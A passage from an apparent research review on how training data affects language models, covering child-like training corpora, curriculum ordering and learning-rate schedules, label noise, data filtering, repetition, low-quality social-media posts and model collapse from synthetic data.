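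Models failed to learn some grammar whatever text they were trained on. To turn "the boy who is smiling is tall" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front and gets "is the boy who is smiling tall?" Models trained on speech to children tend to follow the simpler, wrong rule of moving the first "is", which gives "is the boy who smiling is tall?" Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on up to 50 million words hardly did better than guessing on questions of this type, and that more text didn't help. They estimate that a five-year-old has heard about 50 million words and has grammar close to an adult's.

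Perhaps the models' training data lacked the back-and-forth of conversation. Researchers often split transcripts into separate sentences, which hides that one person is answering another. Padovani and colleagues kept three turns together and trained a model on 10 million words of only conversations between children and their caregivers. They compared it with a model trained on the more varied BabyLM text.

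The dialogue model was better at distinguishing a child's real reply from a random one, scoring 64% against the other model's 58%. But it was worse on the grammar pairs, scoring 56% against 72%. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the other model's training text was larger as well as more varied.

The team then tried to teach the dialogue model to communicate. In one approach, the model replied to something a mother had said and received a reward. The reward was based on how closely the reply matched one from a larger model, on a mark out of five, or on how plausible it was according to the larger model. None of these rewards improved the model's ability to pick out real replies, and most made it slightly worse. Training it directly to prefer real children's replies over random ones raised its score on that task to 68%. Neither approach improved its grammar.

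An earlier experiment rewarded a model for avoiding sentences that would make a parent ask what the child meant. The model produced fewer ungrammatical sentences but did no better on most grammar tests. These models seem to have learned little from the feedback beyond what it measured.

### Kindergarten for networks

Easy-to-hard training has worked better for some tasks that involve action. David Hocker, Christine Constantinople and Cristina Savin at New York University started from a gambling game that rats can learn (*Compositional pretraining improves computational efficiency and matches animal behaviour on complex tasks*, 2025). A sound indicates how much water is on offer. The rat can wait for the water, without knowing how long that will take, or give up and try for a new offer. Larger and smaller offers come in long runs, with no signal to show which kind of run is under way, so the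 rat does best if it works this out.

The researchers trained neural networks to play this game by trial and reward. Some networks first practised simpler tasks that each exercised one skill the game required, such as keeping something in memory. The team called this kindergarten curriculum learning. These networks learned the full game faster. They also played more like rats, by inferring the hidden runs, which networks with more conventional preparation failed to do. These networks' early practice had given them slowly changing internal activity, which they could use to keep track of things over long periods.

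This is a clearer success for easy-to-hard training than anything in BabyLM, probably in large part because of the choice of lessons. The team knew the final task, broke it into parts and taught the parts. Sorting sentences by length doesn't divide grammar this way, since a short sentence may contain a rare construction and a long one may just be a list. Parents lack the team's advantage too, because nobody knows in advance which tasks a child will face after growing up. The experiment therefore supports good lesson planning more than it supports imitating children.

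### What the failures mean

Bazin and colleagues argue that if language models learned grammar as infants do, training them on the kind of speech infants hear instead of an encyclopedia ought to make a difference. It makes little difference, so they think language models and infants are probably different kinds of learner. Yudkowsky's example of a lizard sent to college is a useful comparison, because the lizard's failure to learn is little evidence that the college teaches badly.

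The transcripts also leave out much of what makes speech to children useful. Speech helps children learn sounds and find word boundaries, but a written transcript has no sounds and already separates the words with spaces, so a model trained on it gets neither benefit. Grammar tests also measure vocabulary gains only indirectly. A model's failure to gain from these transcripts is therefore poor evidence that children gain nothing from the speech.

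It is harder to say which missing ingredient matters. Desai and Nair studied how models connect "what" to the gap after "make" in "what did the student make?" Children show signs of understanding such sentences at about 18 months, while the models needed far more language than a child has heard by then. They conclude that a model of how children learn needs built-in biases specific to language. Such biases could explain the difference, but so could an 18-month-old's sight, body and reasons to want an answer. Bazin and colleagues are more careful, and say that the models' failures do not prove that built-in grammar is necessary.

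Successes are easier to interpret than failures, because a single success can disprove the claim that a particular feature is necessary for learning. Vong's model learned what "ball" refers to without a body or goals. Wilcox (2025) similarly reads the first BabyLM round as proof that a model can learn robust grammar from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet by a mechanism plausible for a human mind.

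Even the head-camera experiments rely partly on the child's own abilities. The baby decided where to look, and the toddler picked up the toy and held it close. A model trained on the video benefits from those choices but can't make any, so these experiments can't show what a machine would learn by choosing for itself.

The negative results matter more to AI developers than to researchers studying children, because models trained on text also lack a child's body and drives. If training on parents' speech, or on material in the order a child encounters it, rarely helps a small model of this kind, there is little reason to expect it to make a large one more capable, although nobody has tested this at that size.

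Almost all of these scores measure ability. Choshen and colleagues report one of the few findings about conduct, which is that models trained on the BabyLM text could produce hate speech. The text included racist and sexualized material, and it had a higher share of toxic and hateful sentences than the data used to train some larger models. The researchers released a cleaned version for the 2026 round.

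## Experiments on the order of training data

Ordering training data to resemble childhood rarely helped in BabyLM, but engineers can also sort it in other ways, such as putting the shortest texts, the most common words or the least reliable websites first. Sorting takes little compute compared with training, so even a small benefit would be worth having.

### How to build a curriculum

In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) break a curriculum down into three choices: how to score the difficulty of each example, how quickly to introduce harder examples, and whether to start with the easy examples or the hard ones.

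A difficulty score can come from the example itself, such as the length of a sentence, or from a model that has already trained on the data. Wu and colleagues compared several model-based scores for pictures, including how large a trained network's error was on a picture and how early in training a network began to label it correctly every time. These scores largely agreed. When the pictures were presented in random order, networks of similar design also learned them in much the same order, so a picture's difficulty doesn't depend only on the particular network.

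A steady pace looks like this:

share of examples in use = b + (1 − b) × t / a

Here b is the share of examples used at the start, t is the fraction of training completed, and a is the fraction after which every example is used. With b = 0.2 and a = 0.8, the network starts on the easiest 20% of the pictures. Halfway through training it uses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 70% of them, and it uses all of them for the last fifth.

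Researchers who train language models often order texts from low to high quality instead of by difficulty. The model usually trains on each text only once, so the pace determines when a text is used rather than when it joins a growing pool of training texts.

### Twenty-five thousand image models

Wu and colleagues trained more than 25,000 networks to label pictures. They tested 180 paces for adding pictures to the training set, each with three orders: easiest first, hardest first, and random. The random order was a control to separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of starting with few pictures.

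Many of these curricula beat the average network trained on shuffled pictures. But with so many attempts, some would do so by luck, and the same problem exaggerated the benefit of teaching combinatorics before algebra. To account for this, the team also trained 540 ordinary networks, divided them into 180 groups of three, and compared the curricula with the best group. No curriculum did significantly better than that group, and the direction of the ordering made no difference.

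Curricula helped when training was short. They gave no gain at the usual 17,600 steps, but easy-first networks did better than the others at 1,760 steps, and their lead was larger at 352. At 352 steps the random-order control also beat ordinary training, so part of the benefit came from using fewer pictures rather than from choosing easy ones.

The other success came when the team scrambled 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the labels. Easy-first training won by a wide margin each time. A picture of a cat labelled "truck" is hard to learn, so it comes late in the order. At 20% and 60%, however, the best paces were so slow that training never reached the mislabelled pictures, which means the curriculum worked as a filter.

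Wu and colleagues chose these two conditions because they resemble the training of large language models, which are rarely trained on the same text many times and whose text is much less clean than a standard image dataset. Their results were therefore a reason to try curricula on text, but also a warning that an apparent gain from sorting the data may come from leaving some of it out.

### Sorting text from easy to hard

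Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, trained over 200 language models, mostly with half a billion parameters and on 10 billion tokens of English web text. They scored each text on six measures, including length, readability, variety of words and how much it could be compressed. Scoring all 10 billion tokens cost less than two dollars per measure.

With strict easy-to-hard sorting, most models outperformed the shuffled baseline early on, then lost much of their lead. Sorting by variety of words worked best, reaching a peak score 1.8% higher than the baseline's in 18% fewer steps. Sorting by how predictable a text was to another model did well at first but poorly later. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the least predictable texts, which came last, included a lot of garbage.

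Gentler schemes divided the text into ten groups by difficulty and drew from them in turn. Zhang and colleagues report that, across all the schemes, curricula reached the baseline's performance in 18% to 45% fewer steps. The 45% figure comes from a model that reached only 99.5% of the baseline's best score, and the largest saving for fully matching the baseline was about 42%. Some schemes changed the mix of text as well as its order. One took about a quarter of its text from the hardest group and less than 1% from the easiest.

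The team tested whether order mattered apart from selection. For three curricula that peaked before the end of training, it shuffled the text the model had read up to the peak and trained a new model on it. The new models beat the ordinary baseline, so leaving out the hardest text helped. But they did worse than the models that had read the same text in order, which is good evidence that order helped too, at least in those three cases. The team also repeated its runs of six promising curricula and the baseline, and got similar results each time.

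The most useful result for developers is that models trained first on a curriculum stayed ahead, by up to 3.5%, after training continued on another 10 billion tokens of shuffled text. One such model was still about 3.1 points ahead at 100 billion tokens, and a model with three billion parameters gained 2.0%.

All these models were trained at a fixed learning rate. Developers normally lower the rate towards the end of training, and this difference matters a great deal.

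### The same phases with different reading

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) of the University of Massachusetts Lowell trained models for longer, on 300 billion tokens each. They used Pythia, a family of open models designed for research, in sizes from 14 million to one billion parameters. Every run used the same text, either shuffled or sorted by the age at which people learn its words, by how common the words are, or by the variety of its verbs.

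To find out whether a curriculum changes how a model develops, Elgaar and Amiri took 14 measurements of each model's parameters at intervals during training. A statistical method then grouped the measurements into five recurring states. Models trained in every order went through the same states in the same sequence. Order changed how long they stayed in each state and what they read there. (This analysis covered only the smallest models, and a method limited to five states could miss finer differences.)

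Order still affected the stability of small models. Late in training, models with up to 160 million parameters began to deteriorate if they were trained on shuffled text. A few patterns came to dominate the part of the network that turns its internal state into a choice of word, and the error on text rose again. Models trained on sorted text largely avoided this. Sorting in reverse, from the greatest variety of verbs to the least, lost much of the benefit in accuracy, so the direction of sorting mattered, unlike in the picture experiments.

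The differences had mostly disappeared by 410 million parameters, and there was no sign of them at one billion. Effects on grammar were also inconsistent. Sorting by verbs raised scores on one kind of question by about 9 points on average, but not in the 410-million-parameter model. Sorting by word frequency lowered scores on phrases such as "at most three" by about 14 points.

The curricula were also less childlike than they sound. The lowest-scoring texts, which came first, tended to include computer code and structured data. Sorting by word frequency put programming sites early, medical abstracts near the middle and general web pages late. Elgaar and Amiri therefore can't say whether the difficulty of the language or the change of subject caused the effects.

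### Letting a model choose its own lessons

Perhaps people are bad at guessing which texts help a model learn. In *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025) instead used a model to choose the order. They first trained it on shuffled text. For each document, they then calculated the direction in which it would push the model's parameters and compared this with the average direction for all the documents. The closer the match, the higher the document's influence score. They then trained a second model on text arranged by these scores.

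The team used the 10-million-word BabyLM collection to train small RoBERTa models, which fill in hidden words, and small Llama models, which predict the next word.

| Arrangement of the text | RoBERTa | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Random order (average test score) | 46.6% | 54.1% |
| Most influential half only, shuffled | +12.4 points | about +0.2 |
| By source, from speech to children up to books | +11.8 points | +1.1 |
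| By variety of words | +11.0 points | +3.1 |

The headline gain of 12.4 points therefore came from filtering the data, since the remaining text was in random order. A hand-made curriculum that began with speech to children did almost as well on the same model, and every arrangement the team tried beat random order in that column. The team trained each combination only once, so the most likely explanation is that the random-order RoBERTa model was unusually weak. The largest gain for any Llama model was 4.6 points, on a more balanced version of the data.

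The direction of sorting didn't reliably matter either. Putting influential documents first worked about as well as putting them last. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that sorting in either direction may help because it puts similar documents in the same training step. They attribute their results to the mechanics of training and do not think their curricula resemble a child's development. The arrangements that did resemble one, which moved gradually from easy to hard material without going back, did worse overall than those that covered the whole collection on every pass.

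### Why the best text went to waste

Many curricula place the best text last so that the model has little time to forget it, but the learning rate is usually lowest by then. *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this reduces the benefit of the best text. In the paper's standard setup, the learning rate falls from 0.003 to 0.00001, so a sentence at the end changes the model's parameters roughly 300 times less than it would have at the peak. Shuffling avoids this problem because it spreads good text evenly, so the model sees plenty of it while the learning rate is still high.

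The obvious remedy is to keep the learning rate high, but then the random pushes from individual examples would stay large as well.

Luo and colleagues tested this by training models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of web text. A small program scored each page by its resemblance to sources such as popular answers on a forum for simple explanations. At a constant learning rate, models trained on pages sorted from worst to best were clearly better at predicting good text they had not seen than models trained on shuffled pages. This advantage shrank until it was negligible as the team made the learning rate fall for longer or to a lower level.

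They then looked for another way to remove the randomness. Developers can save copies of a model at intervals and average their parameters. This cancels out many of the random pushes while keeping each step large. The table gives average scores on eight standard tests.

| Learning rate | Random order | Worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Falls gradually throughout training | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| Stays constant, then falls near the end | 50.56 | 50.34 |
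| Stays constant, with the last six copies averaged | 49.94 | 50.95 |

Averaging alone didn't make up for the missing fall in the learning rate, and sorting alone did little. Together they beat the best standard recipe by 0.39 points. Combining both with a milder fall, to about a third of the peak, worked best, scoring 1.64 points above shuffled text with the standard fall. That gain includes the effects of averaging and the milder fall, but in the last row of the table, where only the order differs, sorting accounts for 1.01 points. These gains are modest but require almost no extra resources.

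The team also proved the point for a very simple learner. Suppose the learner has to find a town at kilometre 0 of a road, and its sources place the town at evenly spaced points from kilometre 100 to kilometre 0. If the sources come in random order, the learner ends up near their average, at kilometre 50. If they come in order from least to most accurate, but the learning rate falls over the last tenth of them, the learner roughly averages that last tenth and ends up a few kilometres out. More sources don't help, because the last tenth would still place the town between kilometre 10 and kilometre 0.

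The learner could average a shorter stretch at the end, but every source also has random errors, and these cancel only over a long one. With M sources and an average over the last n, the squared error is, leaving out constant factors,

(n / M)² + 1 / n

The two parts balance when n is about M to the power 2/3. That means the last 100 of 1,000 sources, or 10%, and the last 10,000 of a million, or 1%. With this choice of n, the error keeps shrinking as the data grow. Real text doesn't get steadily closer to the truth like this, so these percentages can't be applied to it directly, but they explain why a fall that suits shuffled data can be far too long for sorted data.

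Zhang and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, which created the best conditions for data order to matter but denied their shuffled baseline the benefit of the usual decline in learning rate. A developer who used their curricula with a standard learning rate schedule might therefore gain less.

### Finding the point where text counts most

In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025), Shane Bergsma, Nolan Dey and Joel Hestness of the chip company Cerebras measured how well a model retains text from each point in training. They tested a finished model again on every batch of its training text, in the original order. The error usually dipped at some point in that order, where the model had retained the text best, and they proposed placing the highest-quality text there.

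To check, they trained ten copies of a 610-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens. Each copy got the same 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of its training. In one version of the experiment, the learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of the steps. The valley and the best place for the code both came before the drop, although the error on new text fell quickly after it.

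Two effects create the valley. Early text fades, partly because a common training method, weight decay, shrinks all the parameters slightly at each step. Late text has little effect if the learning rate is low. How much of one step survives in the finished model is roughly

(learning rate × decay at that step) × (1 − learning rate × decay), multiplied over all later steps

Suppose training lasts 1,000 steps, and the learning rate times the decay is 0.01 for the first 700 steps and 0.0001 after that. Step 700 then has a weight of about 0.0097, the final step 0.0001 and the first step less than 0.00001, so text at step 700 counts nearly a hundred times as much as text at the end. After adding a correction for how far training has progressed, the team predicted the shape of the curve before training a model, and the predictions closely matched the real curves in models with up to 3.3 billion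 parameters.

The curves explain a puzzling result from Meta's Llama 3 models. Meta ended training with a set of school mathematics problems, which greatly improved the 8-billion-parameter model on problems of that kind but did not help the 405-billion-parameter one. Bergsma and colleagues estimate that the large model's final stage lasted only about three steps, at a learning rate that was already tiny and falling to zero. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether large models benefit from ending training with such problems.

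They also gave extra training to a 3.9-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on 900 billion tokens. Mathematical text worked better when it came halfway through the extra training than at the end, at all three learning rates they tried. The differences were small, since this text was only 0.14% of all the model's training data. At the highest rate, the model ended up worse at mathematics than before the extra training, even when the text was well placed.

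### When to start mid-training

Developers rarely sort individual texts, but many of them use mid-training, which is a curriculum of two or three large blocks. Luo and colleagues list OLMo 2, Phi-4 and LongCat-Flash among the models trained this way. A developer with a limited supply of good mathematical text has to decide when to introduce it and how much ordinary web text to mix with it. These are really one decision, because a diluted supply lasts longer and has to start earlier:

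start = 1 − (mathematics as a share of all the text ÷ mathematics as a share of the final mixture)

If mathematics makes up 10% of the text in this part of training, the options include:

| Mathematics in the final mixture | When it has to start |
|---|---|
| 100% | For the last 10% |
| 50% | For the last 20% |
| 25% | For the last 40% |
| 10% | At the beginning |

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (October 2026) compared such options in over 250 training runs. Its main model had 630 million parameters and had already been trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. It was then trained on another 21 billion tokens, of which 10%, 25% or 48% were mathematics, depending on the run.

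When the learning rate fell throughout this period, the model predicted mathematical text better if the mathematics started early, mixed with other data, than if it all came undiluted at the end. When the team kept the learning rate constant and changed nothing else, undiluted mathematics at the end worked best. This reversal appeared with all three amounts of mathematics and in a second type of model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

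The explanation is the same as for sorted text. If the learning rate is falling, introducing mathematics early lets the model take larger steps on it, but also leaves more web text to come, which can weaken what the model has learned. If the rate is constant, starting early has no benefit. This may also be why studies of curricula have contradicted one another, since two teams could test the same orders and reach opposite conclusions because their learning-rate schedules differed, even if neither team was studying the schedule.

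The team then varied when the learning rate began to fall. In all 19 series of runs, it worked best to keep the rate high well after the mathematics had started and lower it only near the end. When the main model was switched suddenly to the new mixture, the best results came from lowering the rate over the last 40% of the mathematical stage. When the share of mathematics rose gradually instead, the best figure was 20%, but that stage was twice as long, so the fall took about the same number of steps. Both figures were half as large for the second type of model, and replacing the mathematics with computer code did not change them for that type.

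A developer would still have to weigh the losses, because undiluted mathematics made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text, whether the learning rate was falling or constant. The study also measured mathematical ability only by how well models predicted mathematical text, and a model that predicts it slightly better may not solve more problems. None of the models in these experiments had more than 3.9 billion parameters, so the percentages may not suit a model hundreds of times larger. The advice to set the order of the data and the learning rate together is more likely to apply to larger models, because the learning rate affects how much each training step changes a model of any size.

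### How far this resembles school

Mid-training looks a little like schooling. A pupil learns to read from whatever is at hand and later studies calculus from a carefully chosen textbook. Similarly, a model trains on general web text before moving on to selected mathematics and code.

The reasons for the order are different, though. Schools teach arithmetic before algebra because students can't understand algebra without it. In the October study, the main model had read 200 billion tokens of web text before the comparison began, so it already had whatever grounding that text could provide. The best time for mathematics then depended on the size of the steps and on how much other text came afterwards, which makes the choice more like deciding when to revise for an exam than deciding what to teach first.

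A good teacher also notices when a pupil is lost and goes back over the material. Zhang's and Luo's teams fixed the order before training started and didn't adjust it to the model's progress. Schoenegger's team came closer to this kind of teaching by using a model to assess what was useful, but that was a different model from the one being trained and had already finished its own training.

Engineers can set how strongly each lesson affects a model, which schools can't do with children. Schools also try to teach children how to behave, but these experiments measured only how well models predicted text and answered test questions. They therefore don't show whether the order of the training data affects a model's values.

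## Experiments with noisy and low-quality data

When Wu and colleagues scrambled some of their picture labels, the best curricula sometimes worked because training never reached the mislabelled pictures. Nobody can separate bad examples this cleanly from trillions of tokens of web text, so other researchers have left them in and measured how much harm they do.

### A hundred random labels for every correct one

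Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept every correctly labelled picture in a training set and added more pictures with random labels. The most extreme case used handwritten digits, with 100 random labels for each correct one. A random label is right one time in ten, so about 11 of every 101 labels were right, while each wrong digit got about 10. A network trained on this mixture still read 91% of new digits correctly.

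Networks tolerated less noise on harder tasks. With ten random labels for each correct one, a network correctly classified 85% of small photographs of ten kinds of object. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds, a network trained with five random labels for each correct one had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of images.

These results are less surprising given that the networks lost no correct examples. In most earlier studies, wrong labels had replaced right ones, and Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct examples does more harm than adding wrong ones. Noise did raise the number of correct examples a network needed. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, a network needed about 2,000 correct examples when each came with 10 random labels, and about 10,000 when each came with 50.

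The kind of noise also mattered. Errors that favoured one wrong label did little extra harm until that label was nearly as frequent as the right one, which is roughly the limit predicted by theory. Mislabelled photographs from the same collection did the most damage, and photographs from a similar collection did about half as much. Images of static with random labels did none, presumably because the network could easily tell them apart from photographs.

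Within one training step, the gradients from randomly labeled examples mostly cancel out, but the remaining signal is weak, as if the batch were smaller. Larger batches partly make up for this, and the best learning rate falls as the noise rises.

### Learning first, memorizing later

A network trained repeatedly on the same noisy examples can eventually memorize them, errors included. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022) and *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks* (2023) review studies that found networks tend to fit correct labels before wrong ones. That is why Wu's mislabelled pictures counted as hard. A network has to learn each mislabelled cat separately, whereas correctly labelled ones have something in common.

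The simplest remedy is to stop training before the network starts memorizing errors. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls early stopping crucial when labels are noisy but says it seldom helps much when they are clean and the classes are easy to separate. A network that has memorized errors may still have internal features that another classifier can use.

Wrong labels also occur in post-training, when a program rewards a model for matching a stored answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced some stored answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer, which is a hard test because the errors are systematic. In most settings, test scores hardly changed when up to 30% of the answers were wrong. However, a Llama model training on mathematics problems learned to match the wrong answers almost as fast as the right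 ones, which suggests it was memorizing.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compared several kinds of faulty reward across several model families. As long as the rewards were still informative on balance, the faults mainly slowed learning.

### What a filter is worth

Web pages aren't labeled for quality, so developers have to decide what counts as good text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes one widely used method. A large Llama model graded 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and the team trained a second program, which takes much less computing power to run, to imitate its grades. That program then graded 15 trillion tokens of web text. The pages that scored at least 3 became FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9% of the original.

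On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu matched the final score of a model trained on Matrix, another public dataset, after training on almost ten times fewer tokens.

*DataComp-LM* (2024) set up a contest in which everyone starts from the same 240 trillion tokens of web text and uses standard training recipes, so that differences in score come from the choice of data. The organizers' own filtered dataset, DCLM-Baseline, took a model with 7 billion parameters to 64% on MMLU. That was 6.6 points above MAP-Neo, the previous best model with open data, for 40% less computing. (Another team had trained MAP-Neo in its own way, so the data may not explain the whole difference.)

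A model's strengths depend partly on what its data filter selects for. *SmolLM2* (2025) compared models trained on 350 billion tokens from either FineWeb-Edu or DCLM-Baseline. FineWeb-Edu did better on school-style questions, while DCLM-Baseline did better on two tests of common sense. DCLM-Baseline's filter had been trained to select text resembling instruction-following examples and popular answers from a forum for simple explanations. A mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM-Baseline nearly matched FineWeb-Edu on the school-style questions.

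Improving a good filter helps much less than introducing one. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) reports that replacing FineWeb-Edu with text from a newer filter raised the average score by about one point, to 39%, and that most of the gain came from a few tests. This web text made up 70% of the mixture, and the mathematics and code stayed the same.

### Reading good text again

Strict filtering leaves less text to train on. Earlier research had found that a model can train on the same text about four times before repetition becomes clearly worse than fresh text. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) tested whether repeating good text could still beat training once on a larger amount of mediocre text. They compared ten passes through DCLM-Baseline with one pass through RefinedWeb, a less strictly filtered collection ten times the size.

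The ten passes gave better results at every computing budget tested, but only with stronger weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters and makes memorizing harder. The table gives the average scores of a 12.6-billion-parameter model on 22 tasks. Every run used 252 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline in total.

| Passes through the text | Usual weight decay | Double weight decay |
|---|---|---|
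| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 |

Fresh good text was still best, and doubling the weight decay recovered a little over half of what ten passes had cost.

Fang and colleagues also found that, in this already filtered collection, pages with many near-copies tended to be better than pages with none. Removing the duplicates and then choosing pages at random lowered the average score from 44.4 to 41.7, because the better pages were no longer more likely to be chosen. Keeping only the pages with many duplicates, one copy of each, raised the score to 45.8, even though this discarded over 96% of the documents.

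Good text is scarcer in most languages than in English. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that a German model trained repeatedly on a small, information-rich selection of text stayed well ahead of one trained on new, randomly chosen text, even far beyond four passes over the selection. Models that started on the broader text and switched to the selection later never quite caught up.

Developers have begun to act on such results. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) began training the two models in *Loop the Loopies!* with four passes through 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text, because they had earlier found that this can work better than one pass through more text of lower quality. They also kept the learning rate constant, partly because Luo had found that a falling rate wastes good text at the end of training.

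### The best filter may be none

The advantage of filtering may disappear with enough computing power. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from the raw web and made five filtered versions. They trained models of different sizes on each version, in some cases for many passes, and looked for the best result regardless of how much computing power it took.

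Models with 15 million parameters did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the raw text. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the raw text if they trained for long enough. They were better at predicting clean English, even though only 28% of the raw text had passed the English filter. The strictest filter kept just 2% of the text, or about 14 million tokens, so models ran out of things to learn from it. But training on the raw text also gave better results than using two of the looser filters, which kept around half of the text.

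The team then deliberately added two kinds of junk text, made-up words in random order and real web pages with their words shuffled. Both made the smallest model worse. However, a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with shuffled pages than without them, except when they outnumbered the normal text eight to one. Even then, it was still improving when training stopped. Mohri and colleagues point out that when "The capital of France is Paris" is shuffled, "France" and "Paris" still appear together, so the page keeps some information.

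They suggest that a large enough model can handle bad text in separate parts of the network, without interfering with the parts that handle good text, while a small model has to use the same parts for both. They proved this for a very simple linear model in which good and bad inputs are completely distinct. The explanation also fits the results with static, since junk that looks nothing like the good data is the easiest to keep separate.

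This doesn't contradict Fang's result. Fang's team compared ten passes through filtered text with one pass through the rest, and expected that very heavy repetition would lose if text became much scarcer than computing power. Mohri and colleagues studied exactly that situation. By their estimate, using the whole 240-trillion-token collection unfiltered would start to pay at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. The largest training runs they knew of used about 5 × 10²⁶:

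10³⁰ ÷ (5 × 10²⁶) = 2,000

Filtering therefore still makes sense at today's scale. The estimate also extrapolates a long way, from samples of at most 10 billion tokens.

### Short, popular posts

Those experiments mixed junk with ordinary text from the start of training. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) instead gave junk to four chat models that had already been trained. They trained the models further on posts from Twitter (now X), and then briefly on instruction-following examples.

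In the main version, junk meant posts of under 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, replies and shares. The comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and no likes, replies or shares. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens. The table shows the results for one of the models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The science questions required step-by-step reasoning, and the risk score measures how readily the model complied with harmful requests.

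| Junk among the posts | Science questions | Finding things in long texts | Risk score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on posts | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Compared with training on long, unpopular posts, training on a mix containing 20% junk had almost no effect, while training on junk alone lowered scores by 15 points on the science questions and 19 on the long texts. But most of the damage to safety appeared as the share of junk rose from 20% to 50%. Even training on the long posts made the model somewhat worse than before, so part of the harm comes from further training on Twitter posts of any kind.

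In 84% of its failures on science questions, the junk-trained model answered without reasoning first. That looks more like a habit picked up from short posts than a loss of knowledge, although length isn't the whole explanation. When the team separated the posts' popularity from their length, popularity alone lowered the science score by 17 points and shortness alone lowered it by 10. Shortness did more harm than popularity on the long texts.

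Xing and colleagues also tried a second definition of junk, in which another model marked posts as junk for clickbait, exaggeration or superficial topics. The effects were mostly weaker. Training only on this junk lowered scores on the science questions by about 9 points, and mixing in 20% better posts eliminated the drop.

The study also gave the models personality questions. Llama's psychopathy score was 2 before any training on posts, 40 after training on posts with no junk, 29 with half junk, and 76 with all junk. A score that varies this erratically is weak evidence of a change in character.

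### Models trained on models

As AI writes more of the web, new models increasingly train on text from older ones. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) warned in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that this could cause "model collapse", in which each generation learns from the last one's output, rare content disappears first, and the output eventually bears little resemblance to the original data.

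The main cause is the luck of the draw. Suppose a phrase makes up one in 1,000 sentences, and each generation learns from 1,000 sentences that the last one wrote. Even if every model copies the frequencies perfectly, the phrase has a 37% chance of missing from the first sample:

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37

Once it is missing, no later model can recover it. By the tenth sample, there is about an 84% chance that it is gone. Imperfect models also add their own errors.

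Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation for every passage, and fine-tuned the next model on those continuations. Over successive generations, the models' perplexity on real articles rose from 20 to 28. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better.) In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, and performance fell only slightly.

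Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that older data stays on the web when new models come out. They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. When they replaced each batch of generated stories with the next, the models got steadily worse. When they instead added each new batch to the original stories and all earlier batches, the models stayed as good or improved slightly. The larger amount of text didn't explain this, because models trained on ever larger batches of only generated stories still got worse, though more slowly.

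They also proved a version of this for linear learners. If the first model's error is 1, then after ten rounds the errors are roughly:

| What happens to earlier data | Error after 10 rounds | As the rounds continue |
|---|---|---|
| New synthetic data replace it | 10 | grows steadily |
| Ever larger synthetic sets replace it | 2.9 | grows slowly |
| Synthetic data join it | at most 1.55 | never exceeds 1.65 |

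The last row comes from the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., which never exceeds 1.65. With images of faces, adding to the data slowed the decline but did not stop it, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argued in reply that a stable error can still be avoidable. It found that, for a fixed total amount of data, a mixture of real and synthetic examples generally does worse than real examples alone, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. As with the false heights, more data of the same mixture doesn't remove the error. In the paper's simplified model, larger networks could even make the error worse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) adds that keeping the old data protects mathematically well-behaved learners, but others can still collapse.

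Much of this argument is about what "collapse" means. *Position* (2025) treats whether new data replace old and what share of the data stays real as separate questions, and notes that keeping a fixed share of real data is one way to prevent collapse but not the only one. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a survey, is more pessimistic, holding that even a small proportion of synthetic data can start the decline and that a high enough proportion of real data is critical.

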